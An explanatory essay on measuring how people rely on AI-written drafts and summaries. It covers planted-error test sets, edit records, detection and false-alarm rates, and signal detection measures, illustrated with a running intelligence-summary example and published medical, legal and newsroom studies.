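# Measuring reliance on AI drafts and summaries with planted errors and edit records

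## Why agreement rates fail for drafts and summaries

Reliance on AI means using an AI system's output in one's own work. Researchers have mostly measured it where the system gives a single recommendation, such as a diagnosis or a forecast, which a person then follows or overrides. But in much professional use of large language models, the model now writes a draft or a summary, which a doctor, lawyer or analyst edits into a document that goes out under their own name. Such a text contains many statements rather than a single recommendation. Some of the statements may be false, and the text may leave out something the reader needed. A measure of reliance therefore has to cover what the person did with each statement and whether they noticed any omission.

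### How a model writes a summary, and what goes wrong

Developers train a language model on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. When asked to summarise ten reports, the model produces the summary one token at a time, and each token depends on the reports, the instruction and what the model has already written. An early wrong token can therefore lead to further errors, as the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes, because the model continues from text that contains it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why the errors look so much like facts. Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune a model to do well on them may also be tuning it to guess. The guesses are often specific, such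 as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn".

In a summary, a hallucination is a claim that the sources do not support, and an omission is something important in the sources that the summary leaves out. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) use much the same definitions for AI-written medical notes in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" slightly differently, to mean a plausible falsehood. By their definition, a true statement that appears nowhere in the sources is not a hallucination, but a reviewer who can check only the sources must treat it as unsupported.

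Hallucinations are easier to look for than omissions, because a reviewer can take each sentence of the summary and search for its basis. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no passage in the output to inspect, and a summary can have support for every sentence and still lack a decisive qualification. To find omissions, someone must first decide what the summary should have included. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) show in *OmitEHR* how much the result then depends on the search. They ran two automatic omission finders on the same 25 AI-written hospital summaries and gave clinicians each finder's ten strongest candidates per summary. The clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary from a finder trained on what doctors had historically chosen to include, and 3.3 from one in which a language model judged importance.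 Both finders searched the same summaries, so neither figure is a full count of what was missing.

Published rates for the two faults also usually have different denominators, so comparing them directly can mislead. Asgari and colleagues had doctors check 450 AI-written notes against transcripts of the consultations. The doctors marked 191 of 12,999 note sentences as hallucinations (1.47%) and 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences as omissions (3.45%). Omissions were a bit more than twice as common as hallucinations by percentage, but about nine times as common by count. Among faults that could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, there were about three times as many omissions as hallucinations (286 against 84).

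### Reliance, trust and overreliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is behaviour. *Trust in automation* (2004), the review from which much of this vocabulary comes, treats trust as something that guides reliance, so the two are only loosely connected. An analyst who thinks poorly of a tool may still keep its paragraphs because the deadline is in an hour, and a questionnaire about trust would miss that reliance.

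Overreliance means keeping wrong AI output when the reviewer had the means to find the error. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts insecure code from a model despite having the expertise to do otherwise. Whether the reviewer had the means to find the error matters particularly for summaries. If an editor passes on a wrong date from a summary that came without its source reports, this isn't overreliance, because the editor couldn't check the date against them. The organisation's problem is how it gave the editor the work.

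### The usual formulas

In most experiments on reliance, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this two-step design or a longer version of it. Three measures are common. The first two formulas below follow *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), where they are called agreement fraction and switch fraction, and the third follows *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021).

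- Agreement rate = final decisions that match the AI's recommendation ÷ all decisions. If a radiologist reads 100 scans and ends up with the AI's answer on 80, the rate is 0.80.
- Switch rate = decisions on which the person went over to the AI's answer ÷ decisions on which they at first disagreed with it. If the radiologist at first disagreed on 30 of those scans and switched on 10, the rate is 10/30, or 0.33.
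- Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer). A forecaster who starts at 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 140 has a weight of 40/100, or 0.40.

The radiologist's two figures differ because the agreement rate counts all 80 matches, including the 70 where the radiologist already had the same answer as the AI. The AI changed the radiologist's answer in the other 10. In real data, the gap between the two rates can be wide or narrow. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment in which people saw advice from several AI systems, reports an agreement rate of 0.97 and a switch rate of 0.84 in one set of trials where the systems agreed with each other, and rates of 0.91 and 0.56 in another.

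Weight of advice suits numerical estimates. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it fully, and a negative value means they moved away from it. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested good quality. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which the weight was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert, excluding cases where the advice was within five units of the first forecast. Studies usually exclude such cases because dividing by a very small gap between the advice and the first estimate produces extreme values. An average of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved 40% of the way, or that 40% of people copied the advice and the rest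 ignored it.

These numbers don't measure whether the advice was right. To measure overreliance, researchers need to know the correct answer and check how often people ended up with the AI's answer when it was wrong. Even then, conventions differ on how to score a case where the radiologist and the AI independently made the same mistake. One convention in Raees and Papangelis's review counts it as overreliance, and another leaves it out because the AI changed nothing.

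### A summary of ten reports

*Spies Adopt AI But Doubts Arise About Its Reliability* quotes Israel Soong, deputy director of the CIA's Office of AI, imagining a morning when AI agents have already combined the overnight reporting for an officer to review. To apply the formulas to prose like this, suppose an analyst has ten reports and a 300-word summary of them written by a language model. Of the summary's 20 claims, 17 are true and 3 are false, and the summary omits the one report that dissents from the others.

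| Fault | In the reports | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | A shipment left port on 14 March | It left on 4 March |
| Wrong unit | A site lies 40 kilometres from the border | It lies 40 miles from the border |
| Lost qualifier | A transfer of parts is "possible" | The transfer is "confirmed" |
| Omission | One report disputes that any transfer took place | Nothing |

These are ordinary faults. Wrong dates and lost qualifiers both appear in the ten-category list of hallucinations that *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses for summaries of financial text. A single word can carry a serious one. In Kahl, Frieden and colleagues' *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), a summary and the patient's chart disagreed over whether a narrowed heart valve was "moderate" or "severe". (That tool ran on a version of GPT-4 from March 2023,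 so its error rates are history.)

The agreement rate is nearly useless for a document as a whole. An analyst who signs a summary without reading it scores 100%, and so does one who checks every line of an error-free summary. It is also unclear whether an analyst who changes only a comma still counts as agreeing.

Treating the summary as 20 small recommendations and scoring each one can give the best reviewer and one of the worst the same score. An analyst who corrects the three false claims and leaves the rest alone keeps 17 of 20, an agreement rate of 85%. An analyst who misses all three and needlessly changes three true claims has the same rate. Measuring agreement separately for true and false claims would distinguish the two analysts, but that requires already knowing which claims are false, and in ordinary work nobody does.

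Splitting a draft into claims also leaves cases where the analyst neither fully accepts nor fully rejects a claim. The analyst might change "confirmed" to "probable", which is better than the draft but still stronger than the report. They might keep a paragraph's argument but not its wording, or the reverse. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the unit of reliance in such text as variable, because a person can rely on a word, a sentence or the general direction of an answer while rejecting something else in it. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) likewise distinguish between adopting wording, structure, meaning and sentiment, and note that earlier work on overreliance mostly used questions with a right and a wrong option.

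The switch rate has a more basic problem because it requires a first answer, and the analyst had none. They opened the summary before forming a view of the ten reports, since it was meant to save them that effort. Raees and Papangelis observe that studies cannot measure switching if they show the advice at the outset. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) offers a partial remedy for simple decisions. For datasets without first answers, it compares people who saw the advice with a control group who did not, and infers from the difference how often the advice changed their answers. With prose, each member of the control group would write a different summary, and somebody would have to decide which differences from the AI's version counted as disagreement. An experimenter could instead get a first answer by making each analyst write a summary before seeing the AI's, but that would test a way of working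 that few people with access to such a tool would choose.

Weight of advice also needs a first answer, and all three answers must lie on one line. The forecaster's final answer of 140 is two fifths of the way from the first answer, 100, to the advice, 200. An analyst's understanding of ten reports and a model's summary of them don't lie on such a scale. Measures such as edit distance (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other) show how far apart two texts are, but not how important the difference is. Changing "confirmed" back to "possible" replaces only one word in 300, but it changes an important claim.

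All three measures fail for the missing report. It is not among the 20 claims, so the analyst can neither agree with it nor switch to it. If they go back to the reports and add the dissent, the agreement rate on the 20 claims does not change. Reviewers may also be worse at catching omissions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that language models acting as reviewers caught planted additions far more often than planted omissions, though this is only weak evidence about people.

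Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, draw a stronger conclusion from similar difficulties. They argue that AI-assisted writing offers no discrete recommendation to accept and no signal of correctness, so they measure reliance with a 20-item questionnaire about students' habits. The first point also applies to professional summaries, but the second mostly does not. An essay may have no correct version, but a summary's statement that a shipment left port on 14 March can be checked against the source reports.

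### From sources to final document

Intelligence agencies have a practical reason to want a better measure. In "The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI", a June 2026 note in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University says that current policy and tradecraft don't establish how agencies should audit AI's influence on analysis. She worries that an analyst short of time may accept generated text uncritically, and that reviewers of the finished product must then judge reasoning that came partly from a machine. She recommends marking which contributions came from AI and keeping audit logs. The note is an argument and contains no measurements. The logs she proposes would show where the model's text went, but showing whether the analyst caught a wrong date would also require some check against the reports.

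The material for an answer lies along the path that the text takes:

sources → AI draft → human revision → final document

To plant errors, an experimenter puts known faults into the AI draft before the reviewer sees it, then counts how many the reviewer catches. This provides a list of false claims, which ordinary work lacks. In the example, the experimenter might have changed kilometres to miles on purpose. Ibrahim and colleagues propose controlled studies of this kind for text whose fluency makes it hard to tell quality from correctness.

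An edit record documents the revision with the saved draft, the final text, and any log of the changes between them. Nobody has to know in advance what was wrong with the draft. If the analyst corrected the date and rewrote two true sentences, the record shows three changes, but not which of them mattered or whether the analyst read the sentence about miles and believed it.

Following the model's errors covers the whole path from the sources to the final document. An auditor compares the AI draft with the sources, lists the errors the model made on its own, and looks for each one in the final document. This takes the most labour because the auditor must read all ten reports. It would also show that the analyst's finished assessment still calls the transfer "confirmed" and leaves out a report disputing it.

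## How planted errors are made

To measure what reviewers catch, an experimenter needs a draft and a complete list of its faults. Ordinary drafts don't come with such a list, so the experimenter checks a draft until it is clean and then adds faults on purpose. Most published work on planting errors was meant to test or train software, but experimenters can give the same altered texts to people.

### From a clean text to a planted error

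The starting text can come from people or from a model. *ReXErr* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used radiologists' reports on chest X-rays. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference, because peer review gave them a baseline of quality and they were recent enough that the models under test had probably not seen them in training. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton study of false legal citations, used briefs filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could use language models to write them. A test of how people use AI drafts should preferably start from an AI draft, since its style may affect how closely people read it.

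Somebody must then compare the text with its sources, because a reviewer who later catches an error missed at this stage will be marked as raising a false alarm. Liu and colleagues had assumed that appeal briefs were free of errors. When they examined the apparent false alarms of their best AI checker, they found more than ten mistakes by the lawyers, such as a citation to volume 587 of the Supreme Court's reports that should have been to volume 567. They added these mistakes to the list of errors. They also listed doubtful passages separately, so that a checker got credit for flagging one but was not penalized for leaving it unflagged.

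In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers without first assessing the faults the papers already had. The best AI reviewer caught 71 of the planted errors but made 512 comments in all, and Litvak could not say how many of the other comments were right.

The types of error should come from mistakes that models make in the same kind of document. Rao and colleagues studied AI-written X-ray reports that radiologists had marked up, then worked with three radiologists to choose twelve types. Liu and colleagues took five types from court filings. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) draws its types from published corrections, which suits a test of human writing but not necessarily one of AI drafts. Xi and colleagues used no list, because any fixed list leaves gaps. For each paper, they had a model undermine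 a claim that the paper depended on.

For a summary like the analyst's, six types are enough to start with:

| Type | In the reports | In the altered summary |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Nothing about an escort | Two patrol boats escorted the shipment |
| Wrong detail | The site lies 40 kilometres from the border | It lies 40 miles from the border |
| Wrong attribution | A port worker described the cargo | The transport ministry described the cargo |
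| Overstated certainty | A transfer of parts is "possible" | The transfer is "confirmed" |
| Wrong sequence | Guards arrived after the shipment | Guards arrived before the shipment |
| Omission | One report disputes that any transfer took place | Nothing |

These types have no sharp boundaries. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compare the error categories of many published test sets and find that they overlap without matching one to one. For example, one set for dialogue summaries has a category called "stating opinion as fact", which could fall under either attribution or certainty in the table. It helps to plant only one type of error in each place, as Liu and colleagues did with each citation, so that it is clear what a catch or a miss means.

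Inserting an error usually takes more than swapping a word, because the same fact may appear more than once. One example from Rao and colleagues gives the height of a breathing tube's tip above the point where the windpipe divides as 4.3 mm in the findings but 4.3 cm in the conclusion. A reviewer could spot the mismatch without looking at the X-ray. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by falsifying a case name everywhere it occurred in a brief.

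The altered text must also match the correct text in style and detail, or reviewers will learn to recognise it by those differences. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked a model for "plausible but incorrect answers" and then edited these to be as specific as the correct ones. *FLAWS* instructed the model not to produce an error that simply contradicts the next sentence.

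Experts then check that each planted error is false and believable, and that the reviewer could find it with the materials provided. In *FLAWS*, machine-learning researchers accepted 57 of the 58 errors they examined and rejected the other because nobody could have identified it from the paper alone. A clinician who read 100 altered reports for Rao and colleagues found 83 plausible.

Reviewers must have the means to find a planted error. The best AI checker in the Princeton study found every non-existent citation but only 18% of wrong page references. Liu and colleagues explain that the official page numbers are in commercial databases but not in free ones. A person with the same access would fail too, but not because of overreliance.

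Finally, the experimenter records where each error is and how severe it is. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) has the model wrap each error it inserts in a tag that names the error's type, so the tags record both type and location. The experimenter can remove them before anyone reads the text. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a study of hospital ward-round records, rates severity from 0 (no potential harm) to 7 (potential death). Without a severity scale, a reviewer who corrects five trivial errors but misses a dangerous one looks better than a reviewer who corrects only the dangerous one.

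### Planting an omission

A summary leaves out most of its sources by design, so an experimenter who deletes a sentence may only have made the summary shorter.

One safeguard is to ask several experts, before they see any draft, to list what a summary of the ten reports must contain, and to delete only an item they all listed. The deletion must also be complete. If the summary drops the dissent but still says "most reports agree", a reader may suspect from the word "most" that something is missing.

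Reviewers cannot underline an omission, so the experimenter has to decide beforehand which comments count as catching it. "Report 7 disputes the transfer" clearly counts, but "Have we covered every view?" probably shouldn't, since a reviewer could write it on any summary.

The AI reviewers quickly found Litvak's first batch of errors, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. One deletion removed a statistical step that the paper's method requires, and another removed the sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated. Seven of the final 100 errors went undetected by every system, and all seven were omissions.

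One of the seven removed a paper's statements that the study's plan was registered in advance and that all measures were reported. Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would ask about this. Another psychologist might answer that many sound papers lack such statements, and experts should agree on such cases before the test. The AI reviewers also saw only the altered paper, whereas an analyst who has the ten reports can at least look in them for what the summary left out.

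The larger test sets mostly don't include omissions among their planted errors. None of the twelve error types in *ReXErr* simply deletes a finding, although Rao and colleagues write that omissions are clinically serious and often go unnoticed. The nearest type changes a finding from present to absent, which still leaves a false sentence for the reviewer to check. Liu and colleagues altered citations that were already in the briefs, and none of their five error types covers a relevant case that the lawyer failed to cite.

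### By hand, by prompt or by harvest

Writing errors by hand gives the most control. Someone who knows the subject can change the one qualifier that an assessment depends on and leave everything else intact. But this is slow, so hand-made sets tend to be small. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier test of AI reviewers that had only 13 papers. One author's errors may also follow patterns that reviewers come to recognise.

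Prompting a model is much faster. For *ReXErr*, a program sampled three types of error for each X-ray report, normally one that added content, one that changed a detail and one that affected the language. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, then rewrote the report to include them. Some errors are possible only in certain reports (for example, a medical device's position can be changed only if the report mentions a device), so the program searched for keywords and gave more weight to rare details. Even so, only about 6% of the reports in the main set had altered measurements, compared with 38% that had altered locations.

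The method is dated, and it was designed to produce data for training error-correction software. The prompt told GPT-4o to put an error in every sentence if possible, which would make a strange test for a human reviewer. Some of the errors are typing mistakes or homophones, such as "know" for "no", which Rao and colleagues included as human errors. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study of hallucinations across many models, found that modern models seldom make grammatical errors, so these mistakes would look out of place in an AI draft.

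*FLAWS* uses a longer process:

1. A model reads the paper's source file and lists its main falsifiable claims.
2. For each claim, it rewrites one or more passages so that the claim no longer holds, and explains the error. (The models sometimes refused to write false science, and the researchers discarded those cases.)
3. A fresh copy of the model rejects changes that aren't really new errors, or that announce themselves as errors.
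4. A fresh copy rejects errors that it judges too easy. Another then reads the altered paper, knowing that it contains an error, and the researchers discard any error it finds.
5. The program keeps one error for each altered paper.

One of the altered papers was about reviewers who collude to get each other's papers by bidding for them. In the original formula, a bid doubles the score that decides who reviews what. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the formula so that a bid adds only 0.1. The new formula looks reasonable, but it would make bids too weak to support the paper's finding that colluders could obtain up to 30% of the papers they wanted. The record of where the error is therefore includes the sentences that report this finding, although nobody altered them.

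Filtering left about 5% of the errors written by OpenAI's GPT-5 (468 of 9,154) and 32% of those written by Gemini (1,287 of 4,025). A final selection reduced these to 713 pairs of a paper and an error. The best of five models from 2025 found 39% of the errors when allowed ten guesses per paper. That figure depends heavily on the filter, which kept only errors that the model that wrote them later failed to find. An error that a model misses may be easy for a person to find, and vice versa, so an experimenter who wants to test people should try the errors on people first.

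Harvesting means collecting errors that a model made without being asked to. Liu and colleagues used this method for misrepresented holdings (a holding is what a court decided), the type of error they found hardest to plant. They had already built 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs and planted errors in half of the excerpts. They then added 300 statements of holdings that language models had written for an earlier study. That study had labelled a statement as false if two answers from the model disagreed, and by that test 115 of the 300 were sound. Checking each one against Westlaw, a commercial legal database, left only 42 sound.

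A harvested set also contains only the errors that checkers notice. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed AI answers to scholarly questions. Without prompting, only one to three mentioned any particular type of hallucination, and one noticed a false citation because it got the expert's own name wrong. When the experts worked from a list of error types, five identified false citation details. A set harvested without such a list would contain too many easy-to-see errors and would overstate how well reviewers catch errors.

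Belikova and Rykov describe a compromise in which researchers create conditions that make errors likely and keep whatever the model produces. For example, they may withhold a document the model needs to answer a question. The errors are the model's own, but the set contains too many of the kind a missing document causes.

When testing people, it is sensible to collect errors made by the model in use, have experts confirm them, and then plant close copies in clean drafts. The experimenter can then control how many errors there are and where they appear, while keeping them similar to real ones.

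### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) directly compared planted errors with models' own errors in arithmetic. It collected 100 worked multiplications in which a model had made a mistake and cut each one off just before the mistake. An error-planting program then generated 10,000 wrong next steps for each. The model's real mistake was among them in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Generating that many steps makes a match easier to get, but the program also often gave the real mistakes a high probability. However, a step in a multiplication can go wrong in far fewer ways than a sentence in a summary, so the result is weak evidence about planted errors in prose.

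The evidence is thinner for prose. When a clinician calls an altered X-ray report plausible, that means someone could have made the error, not that it is common. Litvak spread errors evenly over categories and acknowledges that nobody knows which ones are common in real papers. Liu and colleagues made their non-existent citations by changing the volume, series or page to implausible values, which may partly explain why their best checker caught all of them. They warn that results may not carry over to real filings. Belikova and Rykov give the same warning about artificial test sets in general, because such sets can carry traces of how they were made.

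Researchers can at least compare the mix of error types, and natural errors look quite different from a planted set made up of invented facts. *HALoGEN* examined 100 hallucinated statements in summaries by the more capable models of its time. The model had misread or garbled something in the source in 83 of them, and had added a fact from outside the source in only 17. One small model produced 11 of those 17.

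Zhu and colleagues also counted omissions. They had GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp write the record of the senior doctor's first ward round for 256 patients with acute poisoning at a hospital in Hubei, China, using the earlier notes. Three senior emergency doctors checked these records and the doctors' original ones against the same notes, without knowing who or what had written each one.

| Errors per record | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek | Doctors |
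|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Both models left something out about six times as often as they made something up. Their fabrication rates did not differ significantly from the doctors', but their omission rates were more than twice as high. The omissions included changes in vital signs and positive findings from abdominal examinations, which matter in a poisoning case. The study covered only one hospital and one kind of record, but omissions also outnumbered hallucinations in the consultation notes that Asgari and colleagues checked.

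In a newsroom study, *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM (a Google tool that answers from documents and cites them) five questions about up to 300 documents on the proposed US ban of TikTok. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often, they made confident but unsupported claims about a document, such as that an article was "written for a general audience", or presented someone's opinion as fact. For example, a senator's view at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok.

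The sample was small and one person did all the marking, so the 30% rate is rough. The kinds of error are more informative. Hagar and colleagues used a published list of hallucination types, such as wrong numbers and wrong times, but almost all the errors they found fell under "miscellaneous". An experimenter who planted errors from that list would have left out most of what these tools got wrong. Their study did not count omissions, and the ward-round study had no separate category for overstated certainty, so neither gives the proportions of all six types above.

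A test that plants only false facts can therefore give a reassuring result about a small part of the problem. Suppose that reviewers of the GPT-5.1 ward-round records would catch 90% of fabrications, 70% of inaccuracies and 30% of omissions. (These three rates are invented for illustration.) A test with only fabrications would report a detection rate of 90%. Across all the errors that GPT-5.1 made, 2.31 per record, the rate would be:

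(0.24 × 0.90 + 0.62 × 0.70 + 1.45 × 0.30) ÷ 2.31 = 0.47

To get the lower figure, the experimenter must plant enough errors of each type to measure a separate rate for it, and must audit some unaltered drafts to learn how often the model makes each type. Litvak recommends this kind of weighting for tests of AI reviewers. The weights hold for one model and one kind of document, so a new model needs a new audit.

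A test that plants only false facts can also lead an organisation to buy the wrong tool. Software that links each sentence of a summary to its source would do well in such a test, because it would help an analyst catch a false date. It would not help with the missing dissent, which has no sentence to link. The sentence that calls the transfer "confirmed" would link to a real report about the transfer, but the analyst would still have to open the report and notice the word "possible".

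## Scoring what reviewers catch and miss

Suppose an analyst checks the summary in the running example against the ten reports. The summary has 17 true claims and 3 false ones, and it omits the dissent. The analyst marks the date, the unit and the word "confirmed" as wrong. They correct the date and unit but change "confirmed" only to "probable". They don't notice the missing dissent, and they change one true claim into a false one.

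- Detection rate = errors the reviewer noticed ÷ errors present. The analyst noticed three of four, or 75%.
- Correction rate = errors the reviewer put right ÷ errors present. The analyst put two of four right, or 50%.
- False alarm rate = correct statements the reviewer wrongly rejected or changed ÷ correct statements present. The analyst spoiled one of 17, or 6%.

The experimenter should set the scoring rules before seeing any reviews. If "probable" counted as a correction, the analyst's correction rate would be 75%. Deleting the sentence about the transfer would remove the false claim, but readers would no longer learn that a transfer was possible. Rewording a true claim without changing its meaning should not count as a false alarm, or reviewers who polish prose would score badly.

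Detection and correction also need different evidence. The final text shows what the reviewer corrected, but only a comment, a mark or an interview can show what they noticed. An analyst who rewrites a paragraph from the reports may remove a wrong date without noticing it.

All these rates count single errors or statements, but an organisation may care more about whole documents. If reviewers have an 80% chance of catching each error, and the errors are independent, they will catch all four in only 41% of summaries (0.8⁴). If they instead catch every error in 80% of summaries and none in the rest, the rates per error and per document are both 80%. Reporting both rates helps to show whether reviewers miss the odd error or barely read some of the documents. False alarms also add up, so a reviewer who wrongly changes 5% of true claims, again independently, will spoil at least one of the 17 in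 58% of summaries.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer can reach a detection rate of 100% by rejecting every claim, but this is easy to spot because the false alarm rate will also be 100%. Less extreme cases are harder to judge. If one reviewer catches more errors than another but also rejects more true claims, they may just be more suspicious.

Signal detection theory separates how suspicious a reviewer is from how well the reviewer can tell true claims from false ones. Psychologists first used it to study perception, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. The theory assumes that every claim raises some doubt in the reviewer, who rejects it if the doubt passes a threshold. False claims raise more doubt on average, but some true claims look odd and some false ones look fine. Lowering the threshold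 therefore catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. To catch more errors without more false alarms, the reviewer must get better at telling true claims from false ones.

With H for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate, the two measures are:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell false claims from true ones. The value of c is negative if the reviewer leans towards rejecting claims and positive if they lean towards accepting them. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example with H at 93.32% and F at 30.85%, for which d′ is 2.0 and c is −0.5.

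If H or F is 0 or 1, z is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of claims. The table applies the formulas to four invented reviewers, each of whom judges 20 false claims and 20 true ones.

| Reviewer | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Right decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 16 | 2 | 85% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
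| Suspicious | 19 | 7 | 80% | 2.03 | −0.63 |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 20 | 50% | 0 | −1.98 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.98 |

A reviewer who rejects every claim ranks first if detection rate is the only measure. The careful reviewer and the suspicious reviewer are almost equally good at telling errors from correct claims, and differ mainly in how much doubt they need before they reject one.

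Knowing which of the two measures has changed helps to choose a remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, so remedies meant to sharpen the inspectors' perception would fail.

Language models that review other models' work provide an extreme case. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. The evidence always included the customer review that revealed the problem. The models caught more than 99% of the errors on average. But one of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and 96% when a recommendation came with a long account of how the assistant had supposedly checked it. This was partly because the customer reviews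 did not state which restaurant they were about. When the reviews were labelled with the restaurant's name, the two figures fell to 25% and 65%. Across all five models, without those labels, adding the long account changed d′ little (from 2.42 to 2.68) but moved c from −0.94 to −1.58.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the models rejected wrong recommendations for the right reason. In 98% of cases, the model named the requirement that the recommendation broke. Tests of people need a similar check, since a reviewer who objects to a sentence's style has not detected the wrong date in it.

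No single value of c is best for every job. The expected harm from a review's errors is the number of misses times the harm from each miss, plus the number of false alarms times the harm from each false alarm. In 1,000 of Chen and colleagues' recommendations, a detailed account of the checks would prevent 7 misses and cause 105 extra false alarms, so it would be worth including only if a miss did more than about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. An analyst may lose ten minutes with the reports to a false alarm, while a wrong "confirmed" could affect a decision about the shipment, so that job may need a fairly suspicious reviewer.

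People also tend to set a lower threshold when errors are common, as Lynn and Barrett (2014) explain in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, so a value of c from a test with many planted errors may not hold in ordinary work. d′ is fully separate from c only if reviewers' doubt follows a normal curve of the same width for true and false claims. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that accept-or-reject decisions cannot be used to test this assumption. Asking reviewers to rate how sure they are about each claim is useful because those ratings can be used to test it.

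Omissions need a different set-up, because nobody can count everything a summary rightly leaves out. The experimenter can give some reviewers a complete summary and others the same summary without the dissent, then ask everyone whether anything important is missing. H is the share who answer yes for the incomplete summary, and F is the share for the complete one. The experimenter should also ask what is missing, since some reviewers will answer yes with something other than the dissent in mind.

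### The CSIRO experiment

Overall accuracy can hide large differences in how many errors people catch. Irons and colleagues showed this in an experiment at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They took three news articles about threatened animals and had a language model extract five answers from each, such as where the study took place and what it found. All 15 answers were right, so the researchers wrote a plausible wrong version of each. One changed a study's location from Scotland to Alberta. Each of 162 members of the US public then judged 15 answers as correct or incorrect, of which 30% were wrong on average.

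Every participant had one of three aids, with 54 people in each group. One group could search the full article as a PDF. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. The last group saw an explanation by a language model, which the researchers had told to justify the answer. (For some of the wrong answers, the model explained why they were wrong instead, and the researchers kept these explanations.)

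| | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Detection rate (derived) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| False alarm rate (derived) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
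| d′ (derived) | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| c (derived) | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

Accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, and the AI explanation nearly halved the time per answer. But people with the AI explanation also accepted far more answers. Together with the accuracy results, this shows that they must have missed many more errors. Someone who compared only accuracy, confidence and time would overlook this and choose the AI explanation.

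The derived rows in the table are not results that Irons and colleagues report. They follow from accuracy and acceptance if exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. Accuracy counts the right answers that people accepted and the wrong answers that they rejected. Acceptance counts the right answers that people accepted and the wrong answers that they accepted. Subtracting acceptance from accuracy removes the right answers:

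accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × H − 0.3 × (1 − H)

H = ½ × [1 + (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ 0.3]

For the full article, the difference is 0.857 − 0.715 = 0.142, which makes H about 0.74. Out of 100 answers, people with the full article would catch 22 of the 30 wrong ones and reject 6 of the 70 right ones. People with the AI explanation would catch 12 of the wrong answers and reject 1 of the right ones.

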